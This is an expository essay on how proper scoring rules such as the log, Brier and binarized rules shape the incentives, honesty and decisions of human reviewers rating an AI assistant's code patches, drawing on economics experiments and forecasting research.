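Suppose 99 percent of the assistant's recommended patches are correct. A lazy reviewer reports 0.99 for all of them. A careful reviewer can sort them into two groups. The safe group contains 90 percent of the patches, each with a 0.999 chance of being correct. Patches in the doubtful group have a 0.909 chance. Sorting reduces the expected log loss per patch by 33 percent, from 0.0560 to 0.0376, but reduces the expected Brier loss by only 7 percent, from 0.0099 to 0.0092. If sorting takes effort, a reviewer paid by the Brier score may reasonably decide not to do it.

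The same holds for recommendations that are rarely right, because all three rules treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 symmetrically. An AI tool that flags possible security holes might be right once in a hundred alerts. The log score gives the person reviewing them a strong reason to distinguish alerts with a 1 in 10 chance of being real from those with a 1 in 1,000 chance.

Whether the team should pay for this sorting depends on the stakes. In the patch example, sorting changes a decision only if the acceptance threshold lies between 0.909 and 0.999, which means that merging a faulty patch does roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much harm as merging a correct one does good. At a threshold of one half, the team merges every patch anyway, so under the log score it would be paying for distinctions that nobody uses.

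Medical statisticians have made a similar complaint about the Brier score. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that it averages over trade-offs no clinician would find plausible. In response, Flores and colleagues derive versions of the Brier and log scores that average only over a relevant interval of thresholds, such as 5 to 20 percent. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) keeps the whole range but weights it unevenly, based on what the evaluator knows about the consequences of errors.

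For the log score, restricting the interval is equivalent to moving any report outside it to the nearer end and then paying the ordinary log score, apart from an amount that depends only on the outcome. The rule remains proper, but it no longer distinguishes between beliefs beyond the same end of the interval.

### Selten's objection

Suppose Ana and Ben review the same 100 patches, of which 3 prove faulty. Ana gives every patch a 0.999 probability of being sound, and Ben gives every patch 0.9. Ben has the better average log score, −0.171 against Ana's −0.208, but Ana has the better Brier score, −0.030 against −0.034. Ana's figure is closer to the actual frequency of 0.97, but she understated the rate of faults by a factor of 30, while Ben overstated it by a factor of about 3. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, the two scores also disagree about which of two sets of real forecasts,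 ASSA and MCSTAT, is better.

If Ana had reported 0.99 instead of 0.999, her average log score would have been −0.148 and she would have beaten Ben, while her Brier score would barely have changed. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to this kind of sensitivity in 1998. Under the log score, a tiny difference between two small probabilities can decide a comparison, and a forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that happens scores minus infinity, no matter how good their other forecasts are.

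Selten favoured the quadratic rule, which he derived from a set of axioms. One of them, neutrality, requires that reporting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8 lower the expected score by as much as reporting 0.8 when the true probability is 0.9. Neyman notes that squared distance is the only Bregman divergence with this symmetry, apart from rescalings. Neutrality is less obviously desirable for AI recommendations than for scientific theories, Selten's subject. Under the log score, reporting 0.999 when the true probability is 0.99 lowers the expected score by 0.0141, while the opposite error lowers it by 0.0067. A team that fears overconfident approvals may well want this larger penalty for overconfidence.

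People usually defend the log score on the grounds that its total is a log-likelihood, which is the right quantity for comparing reviewers' probabilities. In *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues reply that this assumes one of the candidates is true. Neither Ana's nor Ben's probabilities are right, and the likelihood ratio doesn't settle whose are the more useful approximation. For models of human behaviour, d'Eon and colleagues recommend the squared distance between predicted and observed frequencies. That measure needs repeated observations of the same situation, but each patch has only one outcome, so a team could use it only by grouping patches it considers alike.

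Locality is no advantage when there are only two outcomes, so the case for the log score depends on its connection to likelihood and on the value of distinguishing between small risks. Selten's objection seems strongest when extreme reports come from rounding or carelessness. It is weaker when reviewers know in advance how heavily the score penalizes a confident mistake and such a mistake would do serious damage.

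Infinite scores also cause practical problems. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) tests ways for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger AI. Its measure, the agent score difference, compares the score an AI gets for arguing for the true answer with the score it gets for arguing for the false one. The paper defines this measure with log scores "for elegance" but recommends negative Brier scores in practice "to avoid infinities", and uses Brier scores for all its results. A language model judged 100 questions in the experiment, so a single probability of 0 could have made an average log score infinite. Some payment methods also require a bounded score. For example, the binarized scoring rule converts the score into a probability of winning a prize, which must be between 0 and 1.

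A team can keep the log score but avoid its infinite penalty by limiting the probabilities reviewers may report. If the allowed range is 0.01 to 0.99, the worst score is −4.6, and anyone whose belief falls in that range still does best by reporting it. Setting a minimum payment instead would tempt a nearly certain reviewer to report 1.

### Rules designed to reward work

In the comparison so far, the reviewer's belief is fixed. A team may also want the reviewer to investigate before reporting, and some researchers have looked for the proper scoring rules that most encourage this.

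Neyman, Georgy Noarov and Matt Weinberg studied an expert who estimates the bias of a coin. All biases are equally likely at the start, each flip costs the expert a small amount c, and the expert stops when another flip isn't worth c. The expert then reports the probability of heads and is scored on the outcome of one more flip. Noarov (2020), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, describes the same problem using a forecaster who pays for each run of a weather simulation. A reviewer faces a similar choice about when to stop when checking past patches one by one to learn how reliable the assistant is.

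After n flips, another flip shifts the estimate by an amount of order 1/n, and it raises the expected score by about p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2n²). The expert therefore stops after roughly

n = √(p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2c))

flips. Under the log score p(1 − p)G″(p) is always 1, so the expert flips about equally often whatever the bias. Under the Brier score the expert flips a coin with a bias of 0.99 only about a fifth as often as a fair one.

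To make the rules comparable, the researchers scaled each one so that an expert who never flips expects a payoff of 0 and one who knows the bias exactly expects 1 on average. On that scale, the formula implies nearly five times as many flips under the log score as under the Brier score when the bias is 0.99, and about 7 percent fewer when it is 0.5.

The researchers then found the rule that minimises the expert's expected error as the cost per flip approaches zero. The best rule depends on how heavily large errors count. The table gives the smallest achievable error as a fraction of the error under each rule, so a value of 1 means that no rule does better. For squared and fourth-power errors, the fraction is calculated after taking the square root or fourth root.

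| Rule | Absolute error | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Brier | 0.905 | 0.946 | 0.979 |
| Spherical | 0.853 | 0.899 | 0.940 |

The expert's average absolute error is only about 3 percent above the minimum possible under the log score, compared with about 10 percent under the Brier score. The Brier score does better only on measures that raise errors to about the eighth power or higher, where rare large errors dominate. The best rule for absolute error has unbounded penalties, as the log score does. When the expert gives a small probability r to what happens, that rule's penalty grows like r^(−0.4), which is faster than the logarithm. These results assume that all biases are equally likely, which poorly describes an assistant known to be right 99 percent of the time.

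Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, limit the payment differently, by requiring every score to lie between 0 and 1. Their forecaster makes a single choice, whether to investigate, and they look for the proper rule that makes investigating most worthwhile. Consider again the reviewer who believes 0.6 before hearing the assistant's verdict, and afterwards believes 0.8 with probability two thirds and 0.2 with probability one third. The best rule for this reviewer offers two bets:

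- The first pays 2/3 if the patch is correct and nothing if it is faulty.
- The second pays 1 if the patch is faulty and nothing if it is correct.

When the reviewer's belief is 0.6, both bets have an expected payoff of 0.4. After hearing the verdict, the reviewer can choose the better bet, which raises the expected payoff by 0.222 to 0.622. Under the Brier score, with 1 added to fit the range, the verdict raises it by only 0.08.

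The graph of G for this best rule is a V with its tip at the reviewer's starting belief, and all the threshold weight lies at that point. The rule that best rewards the effort is therefore a simple accept-or-reject bet, which reveals only whether the final belief is above or below 0.6. Li and colleagues note that a slight adjustment makes the rule strictly proper while barely weakening the incentive, but the penalty for misreporting is then slight too. The team also has to know the starting belief. Li and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, no rule's worst-case performance can be more than 32 times the Brier score's.

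The log score can satisfy their bound only if reports are limited. If reports run from 0.01 to 0.99, the scores span 4.6 units. When the scores are scaled down to a span of 1, the verdict is worth 0.038, less than half its value under the Brier score. For the assistant that is right 99 percent of the time, the log score does better than the Brier score. With reports from 0.001 to 0.999, sorting the patches is worth 0.0027 under the scaled log score, 0.0007 under the Brier score, and 0.0082 under the best V-shaped rule. The log score's advantage therefore depends partly on whether the team's budget limits the average payment or the worst one, and on how often the AI is wrong.

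Adding up separate scores for many patches can also weaken the incentive to check them. Suppose a reviewer has ten patches, each with an even chance of being correct, and one round of checking has a one in ten chance of settling each patch. If the team averages ten separate V-shaped scores, checking raises the expected score by 0.05. If the team instead lets the reviewer choose one patch after checking and scores only that one, checking raises the expected score by 0.33, because the reviewer has a 65 percent chance of having settled at least one. But the reviewer then has no financial reason to report honestly on the other nine, whereas a sum of log scores would provide one.

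Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, extends this work to reviewers who decide separately whether to investigate each of several questions. Wu also uses the same mathematics to study how much a decision-maker could lose by trusting miscalibrated predictions when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The largest loss again occurs in a choice between two actions.

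## Do people report truthfully when the score is paid in money?

The proof that honest reporting is the best strategy assumed a reviewer who maximises the expected score. If the score is money, such a person values an 80 percent chance of $10 the same as a sure $8, but many people prefer the sure $8. Employers can also change the incentive when they turn scores into pay, for example by setting a minimum bonus of zero or by giving a single prize to the best reviewer.

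### Risk aversion pulls reports toward one half

Economists describe a risk-averse person by a utility function that flattens as the payment grows, so each extra dollar adds less. Suppose the team pays the reviewer $5 plus the log score, which comes to 5 + ln r if the patch is correct and 5 + ln(1 − r) if it is faulty. An honest report of 0.8 earns $4.78 or $3.39. If the reviewer's utility from x dollars is √x, the best report is the one that maximises

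0.8√(5 + ln r) + 0.2√(5 + ln(1 − r)),

which is about 0.775.

For any utility function u, setting the slope of expected utility to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(payment if right)/u′(payment if wrong),

where u′ is the utility of one more dollar. A reviewer who thinks the patch is probably correct gets the lower payment if it proves faulty, and an extra dollar is worth more then. The last fraction is therefore below 1, and the reported odds fall short of the believed odds. In this example the fraction is 0.86, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into 3.44 to 1.

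Reporting 0.775 instead of 0.8 would rarely mislead anyone, but the same reviewer distorts small risks by a larger proportion. If the reviewer's belief is 0.99, the best report is 0.979, which raises the stated chance of a fault from 1 percent to 2.1 percent. The log score's main advantage over the Brier score was that it gives people a reason to distinguish such small risks.

Reporting 0.5 removes the risk, because the payment is then the same whatever happens. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who believes a project will succeed with probability 0.75 and whose pay is 100 times one minus the squared error. Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25, while reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst will therefore report 0.5. The reviewer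 faces a similar choice under the log payment, between a certain $4.31 and an average of $4.50.

Liu and Saona assume exponential utility, −e^(−θz) for a payment of z, where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. Combined with a log payment of b dollars per unit of score, this utility gives a simple formula for the best report:

r/(1 − r) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(1 + θb)).

The reviewer multiplies the log-odds of every belief by 1/(1 + θb) when reporting it. If θb is 0.25, a belief of 0.8 becomes a report of 0.75. Doubling b, the payment per unit, lowers the report to 0.72. A larger b makes careful checking worth the reviewer's time, but it also moves reports further from the reviewer's beliefs, so the team's two aims conflict.

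Whether a larger fixed fee helps depends on the person's utility function. With utility √x, raising the fee from $5 to $50 moves the best report from 0.775 to 0.798, because the score becomes a small part of the payment. With exponential utility, the fee makes no difference.

Paying less per unit of score may not make people risk-neutral. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, 2021), a survey of ways to elicit beliefs, cites Kenneth Arrow's result that people with a smooth utility function are almost risk-neutral when the stakes are small enough, but it also cites experiments in which people avoided risk even over small sums. Small payments also give people little reason to think about their answers, a problem Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 and called "reluctance to bother about trifles".

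A team that knows the reviewer's utility function can design the payment to cancel it out, an idea Liu and Saona credit to Fang and colleagues in 2010. For utility √x, the team would pay (5 + ln r)² or (5 + ln(1 − r))², so the reviewer's utility would be the ordinary log score plus 5. But if the team is wrong and the reviewer is risk-neutral, a reviewer whose belief is 0.8 does best by reporting 0.87.

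The team can also keep the payment unchanged, measure the distortion in a reviewer's reports, and correct for it, a method Charness and colleagues trace to Offerman and colleagues in 2009. The reviewer first reports some probabilities everyone knows, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn. Suppose the reviewer reports 0.75 when the known chance is 0.8, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into 3 to 1. Under exponential utility, a later report of 0.9, or 9 to 1, then implies a belief of 0.94, or 16 to 1. Measuring the distortion takes extra time, and any error carries over into the corrected beliefs.

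### When a share of a fixed sum is enough

Under the linear formula, a risk-neutral reviewer does best by claiming certainty, but a risk-averse reviewer with logarithmic utility does best by reporting honestly. Suppose the team sets aside $100 and pays 100r if the patch is correct and 100(1 − r) if it is faulty. This reviewer gets utility of ln 100 + ln r from the first payment and ln 100 + ln(1 − r) from the second. These are the log scores plus a constant, so the best report is 0.8. Charness and colleagues mention this exception in a footnote.

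Gamblers face the same problem when they divide their money between two bets. Suppose a gambler stakes a share r of their wealth on the patch being correct and the rest on its being faulty, and the winning bet pays back double its stake. Their wealth is multiplied by 2r if the patch is correct and by 2(1 − r) if it is faulty, so the logarithm of their wealth changes by ln 2 plus the log score. These changes add up over a long series of bets, so a gambler who wants the fastest long-run growth should stake 80 percent on an outcome with probability 0.8. The physicist John Kelly published this argument in 1956, and the policy is called proportional betting or Kelly betting. Staking everything on "correct" gives a higher average return, 1.6 times the gambler's wealth per bet against 1.36, but the first faulty patch leaves the gambler with nothing.

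A gambler who reinvests everything therefore has a reason to care about the log score, even though the bets pay in proportion to the stake. But if a salaried reviewer has logarithmic utility over total wealth and already owns w times the sum on offer, their best report under a linear payment for a belief of 0.8 is 0.8 + 0.6w, up to a maximum of 1. Reporting truthfully is therefore best only for a reviewer with almost no other wealth. When $100 is on offer, a reviewer with $34 in savings does best by claiming certainty.

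### A floor under the losses

Few employers could charge a reviewer for a very bad score, so suppose the team counts any score below −3 as −3. A reviewer who is 90% sure a patch is correct but claims certainty scores 0 if it is correct and −3 if it is faulty, for an expected score of −0.300. Reporting 90% honestly has an expected score of −0.325. The reviewer therefore does best on average by claiming certainty, which would be the riskiest report without the floor.

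The floor affects only reviewers who are already fairly sure. With the floor at −3, truthful reporting is still best for beliefs between about 0.13 and 0.87, but reviewers with beliefs above 0.87 do best by reporting 1. The team then could not tell a reviewer with a belief of 0.88 from one with a belief of 0.999. Lowering the floor to −5 moves the upper cut-off to about 0.98.

Limiting the allowed reports avoids this. A range from 0.05 to 0.95 also keeps the worst score at about −3, but a reviewer who believes 0.9 still reports 0.9. The team only loses the ability to distinguish among beliefs below 0.05 and among beliefs above 0.95.

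The team can also create a floor when it totals the bonus. If it adds up a month's fees and scores and doesn't let the total fall below zero, a reviewer whose bonus has already run out can claim certainty without risking money, and can gain if the claim is right.

### Prizes for the best score

Outside laboratories, organisations seldom pay people their scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that most real forecasting happens in contests that rank people by score and reward those at the top. (Michael and colleagues' debate judges, who worked for hourly pay, also had a leaderboard.)

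Suppose two reviewers assess the same patch and the better log score wins a prize. The first believes the patch has an 80 percent chance of being correct, and the second reports 90 percent. If the first reviewer reports honestly, they win only if the patch is faulty, which they think has a 20 percent chance. Reporting 91 percent raises their estimated chance of winning to 80 percent, because they then win whenever the patch is correct. Replacing the log score with the Brier score would not help, because both give the higher report the better score when the patch is correct.

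Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. The winner modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

The incentive to distort forecasts weakens as the number of questions grows, because luck on any one question matters less. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecaster who knew the true probabilities and competed against 30 others under the scoring rule of the forecasting site Metaculus. In a contest of five questions, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5 percent of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3 percent of the time when distorting the forecasts on two questions. After roughly ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

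Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can make honesty strictly the best policy. Such a contest has only a few possible results, while the possible reports form a continuum, so some false report must do as well as the true one. Their remedy is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance of the prize. With two reviewers and a score between 0 and 1, each can win with probability

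½(1 + own score − rival's score).

The reviewer can't control the rival's score, so they maximise their chance of winning by maximising their own expected score. If the score is one minus the squared error, a reviewer who believes 0.8 and faces a rival reporting 0.9 has a 50.5 percent chance of winning by truthfully reporting 0.8 and a 49.4 percent chance by reporting 0.95.

The drawback is that the prize goes almost at random when there is only one patch. For many patches, Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of patches grows, the most accurate person becomes nearly certain to win. People have reason to report truthfully in this version only if they believe that the outcome of one patch tells them nothing about the others.

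### Paying in chances of a prize

The same device removes the effect of risk aversion even when a reviewer has no rivals. Ordinary payments cannot do this unless the team knows the reviewer's utility function. Liu and Saona look for payments that keep people with exponential utility honest however risk-averse they are. Leaving aside reports of complete certainty, they find two kinds. One ignores the report, and the other pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome the person called more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount otherwise. With the second kind, the team could learn only whether a belief is above or below one half.

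The binarized scoring rule recovers the full probability by paying with a lottery. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) traces it to Cedric Smith in 1961, and Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, made it popular. For a prize of $8 it works like this:

1. The reviewer reports r.
2. The team records the outcome Y and calculates the squared error, (r − Y)².
3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
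4. The reviewer wins the $8 if the squared error is smaller than that number, and otherwise gets nothing.

The chance of winning is therefore 1 − (r − Y)². A report of 0.8 gives a 96 percent chance if the patch is correct and a 36 percent chance if it is faulty. A reviewer who believes the patch is 80 percent likely to be correct has an 84 percent chance overall with this report, and no other report gives a higher chance.

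Risk aversion drops out because only two payments are possible. Expected utility is

u(0) + (u(8) − u(0)) × the chance of winning,

and however curved the utility function is, a person who prefers $8 to nothing maximises this by maximising the chance of winning.

An ordinary log score cannot serve as the chance of winning, because it has no lower limit. The team would have to limit the reports, for example to between 0.01 and 0.99, and then rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the percentage chance of winning for a reviewer whose true belief is 0.8.

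| Report | Quadratic, if right | Quadratic, if wrong | Quadratic, overall | Limited log, if right | Limited log, if wrong | Limited log, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75 | 75 | 75.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| 0.70 | 91 | 51 | 83.0 | 92.5 | 74.0 | 88.8 |
| 0.80 | 96 | 36 | 84.0 | 95.4 | 65.2 | 89.3 |
| 0.90 | 99 | 19 | 83.0 | 97.9 | 50.1 | 88.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 80.4 | 100 | 0 | 80.0 |

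By moving their report to 0.5, this reviewer loses 9 percentage points under the quadratic version but only about 4 under the log version. The log version uses most of its range to punish confident mistakes, so the incentive to report truthfully is weaker in the middle of the probability scale.

Early experiments favoured the binarized rule. Hossain and Okui found that people's reports were closer to the true probability under this rule than under an ordinary quadratic payment. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) also found evidence that paying in lottery chances made people behave as if risk-neutral.

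### An experiment where the right answer was known

Researchers usually cannot tell whether a report is honest, because they don't know what the person believes. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) avoided this problem in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* by telling people the probability. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh were told the chance that a computer would choose a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and then had to report that chance. A student who understood the task and wanted to win only had to repeat the number.

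The binarized rule determined each student's chance of winning $8, as in the quadratic columns above. Every student read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. Each treatment had about 60 students, and the treatments differed in what else students learned about the payment. In the main treatment, the screen showed the chance of winning under each urn for any report a student considered. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third group saw no numbers, and students in a fourth saw only the chance they had earned, after each round. The table gives the percentage of reports that differed from the stated probability.

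| What students saw | All reports | Stated probability 0.5 | Other stated probabilities | Others, moved toward one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances for every report | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 |
| Same, with calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 |
| No numbers | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 |
| Feedback only, first two rounds | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 3.1 |
| Feedback only, last two rounds | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 |

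Of the students who saw all the chances, 15 percent reported the stated probability every time, compared with 50 percent of those who saw no numbers. False reports missed by 17 percentage points on average, too much to be slips of the mouse. In the main treatment, false reports moved toward one half more often than toward the nearer extreme, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.058). There is much stronger evidence that showing the numbers increased the pull toward one half.

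Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the misreporting. The binarized rule should remove its effect, and the students' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict who misreported. The calculator helped, which suggests that some students had trouble combining the two chances. Others seem to have hedged deliberately. Several wrote afterwards that they liked reporting 50 percent because it gave them a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Hedging also cost little money. A student who was told 0.8 and reported 0.7 lowered the chance of winning from 84 to 83 percent, a loss worth 8 cents.

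Danz and colleagues ran a further treatment without the question about beliefs. They told students the chance of red and asked them to choose a pair of winning chances from a list like the one above. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance, and their choices again leaned toward the middle. The wording of the belief question is therefore unlikely to explain this pattern.

The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more overconfident than women about their performance, which helped explain why more men chose to compete. They found this gap in confidence only when participants saw no numbers about the payment. A team that used such distorted reports to compare its reviewers' confidence could also miss a real difference.

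The natural advice is to tell reviewers that reporting truthfully is their best policy and leave out the numbers. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* adds that experimenters can honestly say this only when the payment makes it true, which would rule out saying it about a log score with a floor. The instruction may also lose its effect over time. Reviewers who receive a payment for every patch will see how their reports turn into money, as the students in the feedback treatment did, and false reports in that treatment rose from 22 to 34 percent within ten rounds. Most of the late errors there moved toward the nearer extreme, though, so learning from feedback may not produce the same hedging as seeing the whole schedule.

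### How well the result has held up

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the bias toward the centre. The result held under other reasonable analyses, but the report added no new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment that asked people for the chances of various results in the UK National Lottery, but recruited only 8 of the 140 people hoped for at a conference.

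*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule with two alternatives. One was simply asking people, with no payment for accuracy, and the other was paying them through a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds. Both paid methods took people more time and effort than simply asking and led to larger errors, with the largest under the binarized rule. People with better probabilistic reasoning made smaller errors when choosing between the bet and the lottery, but not under the binarized rule.

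Researchers disagree about how far to generalise from this. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper payments produced better reports than improper ones, which in turn produced better reports than no payment. Charness and colleagues conclude from their survey that unpaid answers do about as well as complex paid methods, and suspect that simpler payments would beat both, although few studies have tried them. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a later review by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. But repeating a known probability takes no effort, whereas a reviewer has to read the patch before forming a belief, so payment might make reviewers read more carefully even if it distorts what they report.

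### Log payments in the laboratory

Unlike the experiments on the binarized rule above, the Palfrey and Wang study that showed how the linear formula encourages extreme forecasts also paid some people by the log score. For each forecast of a player's move, one group received $1 plus 45 cents times the log score, and another received $1 minus the squared error. Every forecast had to lie between 10 and 90 percent.

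The log group's forecasts stayed much closer to 50 than the quadratic group's, although both rules are strictly proper and in theory should have led to similar forecasts. The average distance from 50 was 10 percentage points in the log group and 16 in the quadratic group. Only 2.5 percent of the log group's forecasts were at the limits of 10 or 90, compared with 19.6 percent of the quadratic group's.

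Palfrey and Wang doubt that risk aversion explains the gap, because common forms of it would distort both groups' forecasts about equally. With utility √x and a belief of 0.8, the best reports under their two payments are about 0.73 and 0.74. They suggest that a dislike of losses may explain why the log group made so few forecasts at the limits. A forecast of 90 that proved wrong lost 4 cents under the log payment but earned 19 cents under the quadratic one. A dislike of losses would not explain why the log group was also more cautious at less extreme values, and Palfrey and Wang leave that question open.

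The log group's more cautious forecasts may have been honest. When students in the quadratic group gave a colour the maximum of 90 percent, the player chose it little more than half the time, so those forecasts were overconfident. But neither group was more accurate or better calibrated overall. The forecasts alone cannot show whether the log payment led overconfident students to reconsider or to hide confidence they still felt.

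Repeating the Pittsburgh experiment with a log payment would help show whether people report truthfully under that rule, because the researchers would know the right report. Students would still be tempted to hedge. Moving a report from 0.8 to 0.7 under the log score gains about three times as much if the less likely outcome occurs as it loses if the more likely one does, and the ratio is about the same under the quadratic rule. The two rules differ more when the right report is close to 1. Under the log score, reporting 0.89 instead of 0.99 lowers the expected payment about three times as much as reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8, while under the quadratic rule the two reductions are equal. If the Pittsburgh students hedged because it cost them little, a log payment should reduce hedging most among people who are nearly certain.

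## Does a well-scored report lead to the right decision to accept or reject?

Suppose the payment works as intended, so that a reviewer who cares only about the score reports 0.8 because they believe it. The team still has to decide whether to merge the patch, and it bears the consequences. The log score depends on the report and the outcome, but not on how much harm a faulty patch would do, so the best-scoring reports do not always lead to the best decisions.

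### From a report to a decision

Let g be the team's gain from accepting a right recommendation and l its loss from accepting a wrong one, and let rejecting be worth zero. The acceptance threshold has the same form as before,

t = l/(g + l),

but the team's stakes now set it instead of the reviewer's pay.

Rejecting seldom has a payoff of exactly zero, so the threshold has to be based on the difference in payoff between accepting and rejecting. The earlier stakes of 1 and 9 give a threshold of 0.9. But if rejecting a sound patch means that someone has to write another, which lowers the payoff by 2, then accepting it is better than rejecting it by 3 instead of 1. With g = 3, the threshold drops to 0.75, so a patch with a 0.8 chance of being correct is worth merging.

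The team should accept a patch whenever an honest report is above t and reject it whenever the report is below t. If it instead merges a random 80 percent of the patches rated 0.8, a habit psychologists call probability matching, it makes worse decisions from the same honest reports. With equal stakes, the share of right decisions falls from 80 to 68 percent, as it did with the earlier random draw. With g = 1 and l = 9, the team loses an average of 0.8 per patch, while rejecting all of them would lose nothing.

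*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives a similar example. A user who is right 60 percent of the time alone gets an aid that is right 70 percent of the time. The user accepts half of the aid's advice. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left and is right only 40 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is 55 percent, which is worse than having no aid. Accuracy rises linearly with the chance of accepting, so this user should accept routinely. But the example assumes that the user can't tell good advice from bad. A reviewer whose reports are higher for sound patches than for faulty ones can partly tell them apart, and the team does better by applying a threshold to those reports.

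Applying the threshold directly to the report is a mistake if the reviewer is poorly calibrated. If 92 percent of the patches a reviewer rates at 0.8 prove correct, a team with a threshold of 0.9 should merge them. The team can learn this correction from past outcomes and apply it before deciding. It should keep paying the log score on the original report, so that a reviewer who cares only about the score has no reason to change their reports.

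### Better scores, worse decisions

Cara and Dev review the same two patches for a team with g = 1 and l = 9. Given the evidence, patch A has a 0.95 chance of being correct and patch B has a 0.85 chance, so the team should merge A and reject B.

| | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Report for patch A (true chance 0.95) | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Report for patch B (true chance 0.85) | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Average expected log score | −0.322 | −0.406 |
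| Decisions at a threshold of 0.9 | reject both | merge A, reject B |
| Total expected value to the team | 0 | 0.5 |

Cara's expected score is much better than Dev's, and she would also do better under the Brier score. But her report for patch A is one percentage point too low for the team to merge it. Dev badly underrates patch B, but this does no harm because the team should reject it anyway.

This is consistent with strict propriety, because the true probabilities would have earned the best expected score and led to the best decisions. The two criteria disagree only about how to rank imperfect reports. A report loses the team nothing if it is on the same side of the threshold as the true probability, however far off it is. Otherwise, it loses the team (g + l)|p − t| on average, where p is now the true probability. For Cara's report on patch A, this is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5.

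A good enough score does limit the expected loss from a bad decision. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a report whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probability is D lies within √(D/2) of that probability. The expected loss is therefore at most (g + l)√(D/2). For Cara's report on patch A, D is 0.0226 and the limit is 1.06, about twice the actual loss. Halving the limit requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

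Similar reversals occur with real forecasts. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer, which doctors can use to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Experts recommend different risk thresholds for taking the drug, ranging from 1.66 to 3 percent. One model, trained for a 2 percent threshold, had the worst overall log loss, at 0.193 against about 0.155 for the others. But it had the best log loss when averaged over only the recommended range of thresholds, at 0.0123 against 0.0153. A hospital choosing by the overall score would have picked a worse model for this decision.

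Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared a European weather centre's physics-based forecasts for 2021 with those of a machine-learning model. The two systems' temperature forecasts 15 days ahead did about equally well on a standard proper score. The researchers then simulated farmers using the forecasts to decide whether to protect crops from frost. The machine-learning forecasts led to costs up to 15 percent lower than the physics-based forecasts did for hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, but up to 11 percent higher for sensitive crops. These percentages are only illustrative, because Raeth and Ludwig made up the cost figures after finding none for real decisions. The two systems differed little in a third task, in which wind farms had to promise an amount of power and the right choice depended on the whole range of possible wind speeds. The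 researchers suspect that an overall score is a better guide when decisions depend on the whole range of outcomes.

Switching to the Brier score would not solve the problem, because it also counts thresholds that the person deciding never uses, as *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out.

### Information that changes no decision

Suppose the reviewer's belief is 0.8, and reading one more message from the assistant would move it to 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability. The message carries 0.032 nats of information (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms). At $10 per unit of score, reading it raises the reviewer's expected payment by 32 cents.

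The message may still be worth nothing to the team, like the assistant's verdict in the earlier example. If the threshold is one half, the team merges the patch at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, so the message doesn't change its decision. If g = 1 and l = 3, the threshold is 0.75. The team then merges without the message and expects a payoff of 0.2. With the message, it merges at 0.9, expecting 0.6, and rejects at 0.7, expecting 0, for an average of 0.3. The message is therefore worth 0.1. It has value only for thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and the 0.032 is a weighted sum of its values over that range.

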